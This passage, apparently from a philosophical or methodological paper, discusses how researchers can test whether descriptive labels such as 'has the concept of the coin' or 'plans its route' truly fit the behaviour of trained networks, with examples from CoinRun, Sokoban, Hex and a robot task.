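If a label fails to predict what a network does, the label may be wrong, and a different one should then do better on the same cases. In CoinRun, for example, "it has the concept of the coin" failed when researchers moved the coin, but "it heads for the end of the level" correctly predicted what the network did.

A label may instead be too specific, in which case a broader one will succeed. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, their network sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one. So "it always looks for the best available route" is false, but "it plans its route" still holds. If the robot approached green cubes unpredictably, the label *green* would fail in the same way, but "it approaches things like its training targets" might still predict how it responds to green balls and red cubes in new lighting.

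The third possibility is that the label is empty. An empty label is hard to detect because it never clearly fails. For example, a researcher can keep redefining king safety to fit the results. She will find out that the label is empty only if she uses it to make predictions in advance and they are no better than predictions based on a record of earlier games.

Researchers should also check that the test was fair before they attribute a failed prediction to the label. The Hex program often filled dead cells, which may mean that it failed to recognise them. But training rewarded it only for winning, so a wasted move wasn't penalised once the result was no longer in doubt. Lovering and colleagues accept that the program may have recognised the dead cells and filled them anyway. They could test this on boards where the program loses if it fills a dead cell instead of making a necessary move elsewhere.

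A sceptic might accept every successful prediction and still object to the word "plan". Stich, who thought that no English sentence fitted Fido's belief about the bone, could say that the word implies far more than the Sokoban network has. People who plan can usually put a plan aside and return to it, or drop it when their aims change. But once the sceptic names a missing ability, researchers can often test for it. They could interrupt the network halfway along a route by moving the player to another part of the maze, then check whether the network still represents the old route when the player returns.
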